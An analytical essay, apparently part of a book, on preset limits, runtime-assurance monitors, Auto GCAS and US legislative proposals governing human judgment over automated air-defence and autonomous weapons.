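A higher layer can enforce a constraint by fixing it beforehand and leaving a fast mechanism to apply it. Under Premise 3 of the argument against the supervisor, it can do so only by checking individual decisions. But a haulage company that wants its lorries to stay below 90 km/h can fit each one with a speed limiter. The managers may spend weeks choosing the limit, and the device then applies it many times a second without them.

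For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. People can specify the constraint in advance.
2. The machine can observe when it is close to violating the constraint.
3. A safe fallback exists, meaning something the machine can do instead that doesn't cause another loss.
4. Someone reviews the limit as conditions change.

The speed limiter easily meets the first two conditions. Its fallback is to cut engine power, which is usually safe but less so when a lorry is halfway through overtaking. A limiter set for motorways also won't stop a lorry from doing 80 km/h past a school, unless someone adds a lower limit for towns.

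### Passive controls and interlocks

The simplest mechanisms don't sense or compute anything. Leveson calls a control passive if it maintains safety just by being there, as a fence does, or if it relies on a physical principle such as gravity. Old railway signals had weights attached so that the arm dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. Some aircraft have landing gear that drops and locks into place if the system that raises it loses pressure. In both cases, the designer chose the safe position in advance, and gravity moves the part there when the equipment fails.

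An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of states. The designers of Leveson's chemical reactor could have used a mechanical link that kept the catalyst valve shut whenever the water valve was shut. They used software instead, which is an active control and has more ways to fail. Engineers often have good reasons to choose active controls, which are more flexible, weigh less and work over long distances. Air defence has little choice but to use them, because a metal stop can keep a gun from pointing at its own ship but can't be used to identify which side an aircraft belongs to.

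Leveson also gives rules for handling failures. If an interlock fails, the function it protects should halt. A command that increases the hazard, such as arming a weapon, should need several inputs, and any failure should block it. A command that reduces the hazard, such as making a weapon safe, should be possible to trigger in several ways. At the invented battery, this would mean leaving automatic mode as soon as the friend-or-foe equipment stopped working, and giving more than one person a hold button. These rules assume that one state is safer than the other, which is true of a weapon in storage but not always of one that is defending people.

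### A backup controller that takes over in time

Runtime assurance is a more flexible kind of preset limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that watches a system as it runs and overrides the main controller when necessary. The main controller can be a person, or software too complex to verify. In one common form, the Simplex architecture, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup controller.

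Deciding when to switch to the backup is the difficult part. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not violated the constraint "do not hit the wall", but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the smaller set of states from which the backup can still stop it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable and describes a common technique of switching even earlier, by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks.

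Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and the backup controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which gives 25 metres. But half a second can pass before the brakes take hold, including the wait for the next check, and the driver may be accelerating at 4 metres per second squared during that time. In that case, the car travels 10.5 metres before it starts braking and reaches 22 metres per second, so it needs a further 30.25 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to take over about 41 metres from the wall.

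In general, for speed v, delay T, worst-case acceleration a and braking rate b, the distance is:

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

| Assumptions | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Brakes act at once | 25 m |
| Half-second delay, steady speed | 35 m |
| Half-second delay, driver accelerating | 41 m |
| The same on a wet road, with half the braking | 71 m |

The monitor needs the right braking rate, but it does not need to determine why the driver is heading for the wall. If it used the dry-road limit on a wet road, it would take over 41 metres from the wall and the car would hit the wall at about 16 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the protection holds only if the backup controller and the switching software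 run correctly.

A limit can also be too cautious. A wet-road limit used on a dry road would take control from the driver 30 metres too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a Simplex system can allow the main controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify the backup to handle. They give the system several backups and let it choose among them according to the situation. The system kept its safety guarantees when they introduced faults, and when the main controller was software trained by imitation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same architecture for machine-learning systems that nobody can fully verify, because the backup doesn't depend on how the main controller works.

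### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. The order was correct and came in time, but the unconscious student could not act on it. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

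Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system carries out the recovery. The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre, which pilots already know from their training, and the pilot can interrupt it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system, which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA, has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum when announcing that Israel would install the system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12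 pilots and 11 aircraft.

These figures come from the system's developers, and they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent and any recoveries it made needlessly. Even so, they are better evidence than exists for most human supervision. The system records every activation, so someone can review the dive and judge whether the aircraft would have crashed. Nobody has a comparable record of the wrongful engagements that air-defence officers stopped. AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but that is a claim about capability rather than a measured result.

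Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim. By choosing the manoeuvre and its margins in advance, engineers who never saw the student's dive enforced a constraint that the instructor watching it could not.

The engineers also carefully defined when the system should do nothing. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

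This restraint matters because pilots can turn the system off, and they may do so if it interferes too often, even if its limits are well designed. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Having the off switch also helped pilots trust the system. For low flying, they can select a mode with smaller buffers.

Auto GCAS also has a task unusually well suited to automation. The terrain is fixed and mapped, nobody has to decide whether a target is hostile, and pulling up seldom hurts anyone.

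### Area, duration and target type

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed a different kind of limit for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the ICRC argues that a person who activates such a weapon can't tell exactly what it will strike, or when and where, but must still make sure, at the moment of activation, that every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC argues that this is possible only if strict limits reduce the number of things that could happen.

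The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by target type, duration, area, scale and situation, and require human supervisors who can intervene. ICRC (2026) repeats these demands. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets similar limits on time and area.

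The limits differ in how well a machine can apply them.

| Limit | How a machine could apply it | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Compare positions with a stored map | A friendly aircraft or a civilian enters the area |
| Duration | Stop when a clock runs out | Conditions change before then |
| Number of strikes | Count them | The first strike is wrong |
| Target type | Match sensor readings to a stored profile | Something else fits the profile |
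| No civilians present | Usually can't, so people must check the area or fence it off | Someone enters unnoticed |

An automated system can stay within limits on area, duration or number of strikes without identifying anything. A limit on target type is much weaker, because it relies on the classifier whose mistakes it is meant to contain. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were a limit of this sort, and the descending Tornado met them.

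The ICRC proposes allowing only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Their legal status is unlikely to change between the weapon's activation and its strike, and they are easier to recognise. A weapon that searches for the sound and shape of a particular submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that searches for utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

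Air-defence commanders also set limits through weapons-control orders, which set how certain every unit must be before it fires. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander can change the order for a whole force with one message, so these orders suit conditions that change by the hour. But they still depend on identification, and the self-defence exception would have covered the shot at the Tornado.

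The ICRC observes that armed forces already impose many such limits. They generally use these weapons against military objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who can step in. Current practice is therefore evidence for combining limits with supervision, but it provides little evidence of how well limits would work alone.

### Automated civilian warnings in Israel

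Gopalaswamy and Dant hold up Israel's warning system, which alerts people but does not fire at anything, as a model of preset rules that work in seconds. A radar detection can trigger a warning without human involvement because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches.

Israel's Home Front Command, the part of the military that protects civilians, has divided the country into zones. When a projectile appears to be heading for a zone, all the sirens there sound, as Breaking Defense's *Smaller polygons and cell alerts* (2025) explains. An Israeli military official quoted in The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* said there are around 1,700 zones, each with a preset warning time of between 15 and 90 seconds. Early warnings also go to places where debris from an interception may fall. Staff can trigger an alert by hand if the system misses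 a threat, according to Ynetnews' *That piercing phone alert?*.

A false alarm that sends people to a shelter does far less harm than shooting down an airliner. Hobbs and colleagues similarly compare Auto GCAS, which can tolerate very few false alarms, with lift doors, which can tolerate many because passengers can take the stairs.

The official told The Media Line that sending half the country to shelter every time would damage the economy, schools and public trust. In June 2019 the military replaced 255 large zones with the present 1,700, partly to prevent what OSAC, a US government security advisory council, calls "message fatigue". It also delays warnings. Israel National News reports that people in central Israel could have two and a half minutes' warning instead of one and a half, but the system waits until it can calculate the trajectory with more certainty. Residents have asked why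 it should wait when lives are at stake. Someone had to choose in advance between earlier warnings and fewer false ones, and the system now applies that choice automatically.

Ynetnews reported that the load from more than 800 zone alerts disabled warnings to mobile phones before a night-time barrage hit Ramat Gan and Rishon Lezion. The smaller zones spare people needless alarms, but they may have added to that load because they multiply the number of alerts. Drones are also a problem because, unlike rockets, they don't follow a predictable path.

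Gopalaswamy and Dant want the same discipline for American interceptors in orbit. Writing rules early and rehearsing them would help there too. But Israel could learn from thousands of launches partly because its mistakes had minor consequences. Lessons for an orbital programme would have to come mostly from simulation.

### Judgements that resist advance specification

Some constraints depend on facts that nobody knows when setting the limit. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC points out that both the harm and the advantage vary with time and place. Destroying a radar may matter greatly during an air raid but hardly at all a week later, and the street beside it may be empty at dawn and crowded at noon.

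Intent is also hard for an automated system to recognise. An object can become a lawful target because the enemy plans to use it, and the ICRC thinks the signs of such a plan are too varied for a stored profile to capture. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. A radar can measure an aircraft's course but cannot show whether its pilot is attacking or lost.

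The best reply is to set limits under which these questions seldom come up. If a missile is about to hit an airbase, the defenders don't need to know what anyone intended, because even a stray friendly missile would have to be stopped. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles, far from any civilians, doesn't need to keep estimating civilian harm. The ICRC's own proposal sets limits of this kind, as does Wood's careful commander, who sends out the anti-tank weapon only at night and away from building sites.

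This reply fails where nobody can keep other people out of the area where the weapon may fire. In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues describe an imaginary base in a city where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander installs rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically within a preset zone once a guard has given the order. The site is so cramped that the base's own staff sometimes have to be in that zone, so the guns could kill a bystander without firing outside it.

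The ICRC also objects on legal grounds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise says that human input at earlier stages can't replace control during use, and suggests that some systems may have to run at human speed.

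The objection applies to leaving an active weapon unsupervised, but it is much weaker against dividing the work by speed, so that the machine applies a preset limit to each track while a supervisor watches for slower changes that would make the limit wrong. A refugee column approaching the edge of a firing zone may take half an hour to reach it. A supervisor who has no time to judge single shots could well have time to notice the column and suspend firing, provided someone is watching that area.

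### Opponents who learn the limits

An enemy will study an air defence system and adapt to its limits, which the terrain that Auto GCAS avoids cannot do. If attackers learn that a battery never fires into a certain corridor, they will send missiles down it. If they learn that the battery ignores slow objects, they will send slow drones. They may also try to make the battery fire by giving a harmless object the signature of a target. The ICRC lists spoofing and other deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Gopalaswamy and Dant worry about an adversary who has learned what makes a system hand more decisions to the machine.

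Commanders can keep limits secret and change them at irregular intervals, which helps until the enemy has watched enough engagements to work them out. A more robust approach is to require an officer's approval for shots that the limits would otherwise forbid, so that the defence could still engage an attacker using the corridor. This would make the corridor harder to exploit but would not prevent it, because the attacker could fill the corridor with decoys and the officer would again run out of time.

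Some limits are hard to exploit even when attackers know them. If a battery fires automatically only at objects on course to hit the base, a missile on a course that avoids automatic fire will also miss the base, unless it can turn very late.

### When holding fire can also kill

A Simplex system needs a safe state that its backup controller can reach. A car can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can't, so its backup controller may fly in a safe circle instead. An air-defence battery has no equivalent safe option when a missile is approaching. Holding fire is safe if the track is a helicopter but may be fatal if it is a missile. No interceptor was fired in the attack that killed the soldiers at Tower 22.

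However, the fallback can differ by situation. The battery can wait when a track is slow and alone, but firing is the less dangerous default when a fast object is on course to hit the base. Neither default is safe for cases in between, such as a fast jet that is heading for the base and gives no friend-or-foe reply.

Commanders can also make a misidentified track less likely to lead to deaths, even with measures that do not help anyone identify it. If sirens send everyone at the airbase to a shelter, a missile that gets through will kill fewer people, so the officer can hold fire on a doubtful track with less risk. If the battery can destroy its own missiles in flight, a mistaken launch need not kill anyone.

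### Reviewing limits without loosening them

A limit that was right when someone set it can become dangerous even if nobody changes it. Leveson insists that no command is valid forever, and describes a test on a B-1A bomber in which an engineer in the cockpit gave the command to close the weapons bay door. A mechanic working on the door had blocked it mechanically, so it stayed open, but the command remained active. When the block came off several hours later, the door closed and killed a worker. The invented battery's flight corridors went out of date in a similar way.

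Heijnen and colleagues propose four linked cycles of review, for governance, design, development and operation. Reviewers in each slower cycle set the terms for the faster ones and learn from their results. Heijnen and colleagues complain that governance reviews are often one-off, which suits neither the technology nor changing circumstances. For the battery, the operational cycle might take minutes and the governance cycle years.

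Frequent reviews give people more chances to relax a limit. The ICRC warns that current military interest in a broader range of targets and situations could erode existing limits. Rasmussen described this drift, and the Army's early rule against Patriot's automatic mode eroded in the same way.

One safeguard is to make every relaxation temporary, so that the stricter limit returns unless someone at a higher level renews the exception and signs for it. This borrows from Leveson's rule that hazardous commands should need several inputs. An air defence needs more than this safeguard, because a limit that is too strict lets missiles through. Reviewers therefore need evidence of when a limit is too strict as well as when it is too loose. A battery could log every shot that a limit blocked, and headquarters could later check which of those tracks had been friendly. Without such a log, people would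 notice the attackers that a limit let through but not the friendly aircraft it saved, so the pressure would nearly always be to loosen it.

### Limits for the invented battery

The battery must not shoot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and it must intercept incoming missiles. Headquarters can't preset either constraint in that form, but it can preset several narrower ones.

| Narrower constraint | Can headquarters preset it? | Reason |
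|---|---|---|
| Never intercept anything over the nearby civilian airport | Yes | The fire controller can compare the planned interception point with a map |
| Leave automatic mode after 20 minutes unless an officer renews it | Yes | It needs only a clock |
| Stay out of automatic mode unless the friend-or-foe equipment works and the day's codes are loaded | Yes | An interlock can test both |
| Wait for approval before firing at anything slower than 150 metres per second | Yes | Radar measures speed |
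| Fire in time at fast objects on course to hit the base | Mostly | Radar measures speed and course, but a friendly jet could fit the description |
| Never fire at a friendly aircraft | No | No sensor measures which side an aircraft is on |

The speed rule would probably have saved the medical helicopter, which was slow enough that the battery would have waited for approval. Even if nobody at headquarters had answered the telephone, the battery would not have fired. The drawback is that the battery would also wait for approval to fire on a slow attack drone, and an officer who was busy or unsure might let the drone through.

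None of these rules would reliably have saved the Tornado, because it was flying fast towards the battery without a friend-or-foe reply. The interlock might have revealed that the battery's own codes were missing, but it could not have stopped a crew from approving the shot. For aircraft like this one, the battery still needs an officer with a second source of information. Headquarters can make such cases rarer by sending returning aircraft along routes that don't lead towards a battery. This is also a limit set in advance, but it applies to the pilots rather than the weapon.

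## Rules and proposals for automated defence

Headquarters could have preset a speed rule that would probably have spared the medical helicopter, but nobody had required it to. Setting such requirements is the job of the layers above, such as defence ministries, legislatures and international conferences. These layers are controllers too, so the same questions apply to each rule they make: what constraint does it set, who enforces it, what feedback does the enforcer get, and how late does that feedback arrive? Most of the examples here are American because the United States publishes its main rule and is publicly debating how to replace it.

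### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can stop, so Patriot counts as autonomous when it runs in automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

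According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, despite news reports to the contrary. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", a term that a 2018 government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service calls flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

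A commander who decides to switch on a battery for an hour has therefore exercised judgment, even if nobody has time to assess any individual shot. This is close to Wood's view of control, and it is reasonable for a gun that defends a ship in an empty sea. But such a flexible standard is hard to fail. An inspector can't tell whether the invented battery meets it until someone has decided how much judgment is appropriate for that battery.

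More concretely, the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get operator input before continuing. This rule provides the fallback that a preset limit needs, but the commander still chooses the limit, which could be ten minutes or nine hours. Ending the engagement is also much safer for a weapon hunting tanks than for a battery facing an incoming missile.

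The Department of Defense recognises this conflict in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not eliminating as much risk as possible by never firing. That is sensible for air defence, although the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

The display must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, a display like this might have prevented it. The directive requires feedback on the system's status, but it does not require a source of information about the target that is independent of the machine. The officer at the invented battery could have a display that met all these rules and still see nothing about the helicopter except the classifier's label.

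### Senior review and its exemption

Most enforcement of the directive takes place before a weapon enters service. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

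Before development, the reviewing officials verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they verify that operators have adequate training and that someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the use of the weapon that could make it fail. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The review is a good place to ask questions that an officer at a console has no time for, because the officials have months to think.

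Most air defences are exempt from the review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, in local defence against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. The weapon must be protecting a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still meet the requirements on judgment, testing, training and displays, and the department is supposed to document why the weapon qualifies. Commanders also need senior approval before using the weapon in a way the exemption does not cover. If the directive had existed in 2003, Patriot would probably have been exempt from review, but the Army would have violated the directive by leaving the known classification errors out of its crews'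 training.

The exemption is somewhat circular, however. A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This requirement is nearly the same as the delay rule, which the invented battery would often break in a fast raid. Whether operators can really intervene in time is one of the most important things for senior reviewers to examine, but describing a weapon as supervised allows it to avoid their review. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if a military service or agency asks.

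An easy improvement would be to make the exemption depend on test results. A service that wants the exemption would have to show how often trained crews, working at realistic speed, stopped the weapon from engaging a friendly aircraft.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for "urgent military need". AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a law that requires the secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver, and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Patriot's two fatal mistakes in 2003 were 11 days apart, so a notice sent within the 30-day limit could have arrived after both.

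The law also requires a yearly report to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. Congress can learn from this report which weapons are in service, but to judge whether supervision works, it would also need to know how often those weapons selected the wrong target and how often someone stopped them.

The directive also does not apply to automated systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, like the systems that sources described in Gaza, would probably fall outside it unless the department treated the software as part of a weapon.

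### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. In the *Arms Control Today* article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that the memorandum orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, among other measures. The directive's 2023 version was still the latest when the article appeared that summer.

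The order alone does not show whether the new directive will be stricter or looser. The directive could tie the exemption to test results or extend it to more weapons. Liang reports growing unease in the Senate about the administration's changes to AI policy, including a January instruction that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

The secretary of defence has to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The duty to report waivers also carries over to any successor directive. Under these laws, Congress would therefore hear about a weaker rule fairly soon, but only after the change. A general weakness of an internal directive is that the department that has to obey it can also relax it.

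### Proposals in Congress

A statute would be harder to relax than the existing directive, and Democratic senators introduced two bills in June 2026. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The table compares both bills with the directive.

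| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons bill | Kelly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main constraint | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same, with a duty to "consistently monitor" weapons that use AI | "Ultimate human responsibility" |
| Who checks a weapon before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research, who consults the vice chairman | The department's director of testing, for weapons that can act unsupervised |
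| Supervised defence against missiles | Exempt from senior review | Exempt from the policy, the monitoring duty and the review | Not prohibited |
| Feedback to Congress | Waiver notices and a yearly report, under separate laws | A yearly report, and advance notice of some unmonitored weapons | A report and a briefing, each twice a year |

The Coons bill would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It tries to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment" by dividing weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to work as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. Almost any lethal weapon would be at Level 2. The levels indicate how dangerous a weapon is, but the bill does not set out what a person must know or do at either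 one.

The bill's exemption for missile defence is much broader than the directive's. It covers any operator-supervised weapon that engages equipment to intercept a time-critical or saturation attack, whether or not the weapon is defending a particular base or ship. It also lifts more requirements. Exempt weapons would escape the review, the duty to monitor and the testing requirements, which apply only to weapons covered by the bill's general policy. The directive would still apply to exempt weapons while the department kept it in force. The bill would therefore put the strongest statutory rules on new kinds of weapon and leave the department to regulate the kinds involved in most of the known accidents.

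Two other provisions are better. Each approval would last only three years, so someone would have to review the weapon again even if nobody had asked for a change. The bill would also allow an exemption for a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary found after a review that it was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and then notified the defence committees. Any of those committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

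This turns Davidovic's argument into a procedure. The 30 days also come before the decision takes effect, whereas Congress hears of a waiver afterwards. But the secretary would need to know how many errors supervisors catch, and that figure is missing.

The Kelly bill would create a central store of incident reports, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use. Staff would have to report near misses and every case in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", so a wrong target that an officer rejected would count. After a few years, analysts could compare the mistakes that supervisors stopped with the ones they missed, and see whether the proportion stopped differed between weapons, displays or shifts.

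The count would be incomplete, because an officer who wrongly approves a target may never learn of the mistake. The bill partly addresses this gap by requiring weapons to record their targeting data, their decision logic and the operator's actions, and it would protect operators from reprisals for reporting concerns. The testing director would also have to publish standards for how well people and machines perform together. If Congress adopted only one part of either bill, these records and reports would probably do the most good.

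Kelly's main standard, "ultimate human responsibility", is weaker than its name suggests. It means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the weapon's situation and being able to supervise or stop it. However, the requirements for supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and a return to manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore leave out the stop control and argue that it was not appropriate for that design. The standard would be better if it specified which designs may omit a stop control and required a reason for each omission.

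The bill calls for manual control to be available when an enemy is jamming or deceiving the automation. Manual control is useful then only if the operator has information the enemy has not corrupted. The bill's training provisions may therefore matter more. They include regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats by hand, the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade.

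Unlike the five-second proposal, neither bill sets a minimum time for a decision. The display rules and the testing standards might reveal that a system gives people too little time, but no official would have to reject it for that reason alone.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee combined much of both bills in its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. Liang reports that the draft mostly follows the Coons bill but takes substantial parts from Kelly's, including the incident store. The department would have to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, also report that the bill includes Kelly's provision.

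The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the result as putting the department's existing review process into law, with standards for judgment and testing and a list of prohibited uses. These include deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The ban on lethal force is less clear than the nuclear ban, because its strictness depends on what "appropriate" means, while people can agree on what counts as a decision to launch.

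Enforcement would fall largely on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. In STAMP's terms, Congress would be giving a controller more responsibility while the Pentagon reduced its means of action. A law that relied on the office without giving it enough testers could be worse than it looked, because commanders would take the office's certificates as evidence of safety.

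The committee's draft would also have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects its personnel's skills. The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more details to the department.

None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. The Kelly and Coons bills went to the Armed Services Committee in June. The Senate's defence bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debating it failed by 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills, and the House released a text the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences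 Remain* (2026) reported that differences remained. Congress may therefore pass different wording from what senators approved in June.

### Anthropic and limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to the military can also try to limit its use by contract. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use, but the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

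The Pentagon's position is reasonable because elected governments answer for the use of force, the law already restricts it, and commanders need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. Anthropic's is also reasonable, because the developer of a model may know its faults better than the customer does, and a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use. A supplier is well placed to set out what its model can't do safely, but would have difficulty enforcing a limit during operations because it may never see how the military uses the model. Contract limits also apply only to one supplier's product, so the military could buy a less restricted one.

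### Golden Dome and interception from orbit

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for the United States that would include interceptors in orbit. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, described a form of control that would move from full human approval towards automation as a threat grew. Like the invented battery, Golden Dome would have to stop real attacks without shooting at anything else. A mistake could have much worse consequences than at the battery, because the system might shoot at another nuclear power's test missile or a rocket carrying astronauts.

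Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. At that stage it is bright and easy to track, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes. If they burn for B seconds, the sensors need s seconds to detect the launch and form a track, and an interceptor has to fly a distance d at speed u, the decision window is:

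W = B − s − d/u

Suppose s is 45 seconds, and the nearest interceptor is 600 km away and flies at 6 km per second. These figures are illustrative and exclude the time the interceptor needs to accelerate.

| Situation | Engines burn for | Decision window |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-burning missile | 240 s | 95 s |
| Faster-burning missile | 180 s | 35 s |
| Very fast-burning missile | 120 s | None |
| Faster-burning missile, interceptor only 300 km away | 180 s | 85 s |

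Here the interceptor's flight uses up most of the time, so its speed and distance matter a great deal, whereas a faster interceptor would hardly have helped at the ground battery. Halving the distance gives the supervisor 50 more seconds but requires roughly four times as many interceptors, because each one then covers a quarter of the area. The supervisor's time therefore depends partly on how much the defender spends. An opponent can also cancel this gain by building missiles that burn faster.

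Time is short mainly in this early stage. A long-range missile may take nearly half an hour to arrive, and after its engines stop, its warheads coast through space for most of that time. People supervising interceptors aimed at the coasting warheads could have minutes to decide. Using a single level of automation for the whole shield would remove human approval at stages where there is time for it.

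### Who raises the level of automation

There is a good statistical reason to automate more as a threat grows. If countries launched 300 peaceful rockets a year and the shield's classifier mistook 1% of them for attacks, it would produce three false alarms a year, probably in years without any attack. A human check is therefore most useful when the shield detects a single unexpected launch. If 50 missiles rise from known silo fields within a minute, a peaceful explanation is very unlikely, and no officer could examine them one by one.

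The argument assumes that the 50 missiles are real. If someone fed a training recording of such a raid into the live system by mistake, the system would also show 50 missiles. Software that raised the level of automation whenever it detected a large raid would then respond to the false targets by removing the human check that might have caught the mistake.

A scale like Guetlein's therefore needs a rule about who may raise or lower the system's level, and on what evidence. Raising the level is itself a command, and it would be safest to require evidence from a source that does not share the shield's sensors or software, such as intelligence that another country is preparing its forces. The higher level should lapse after a fixed time unless someone renews it, and several people should be able to lower it. The rule should also name the person who can raise the level, because that person makes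 the most important decision about every shot that follows.

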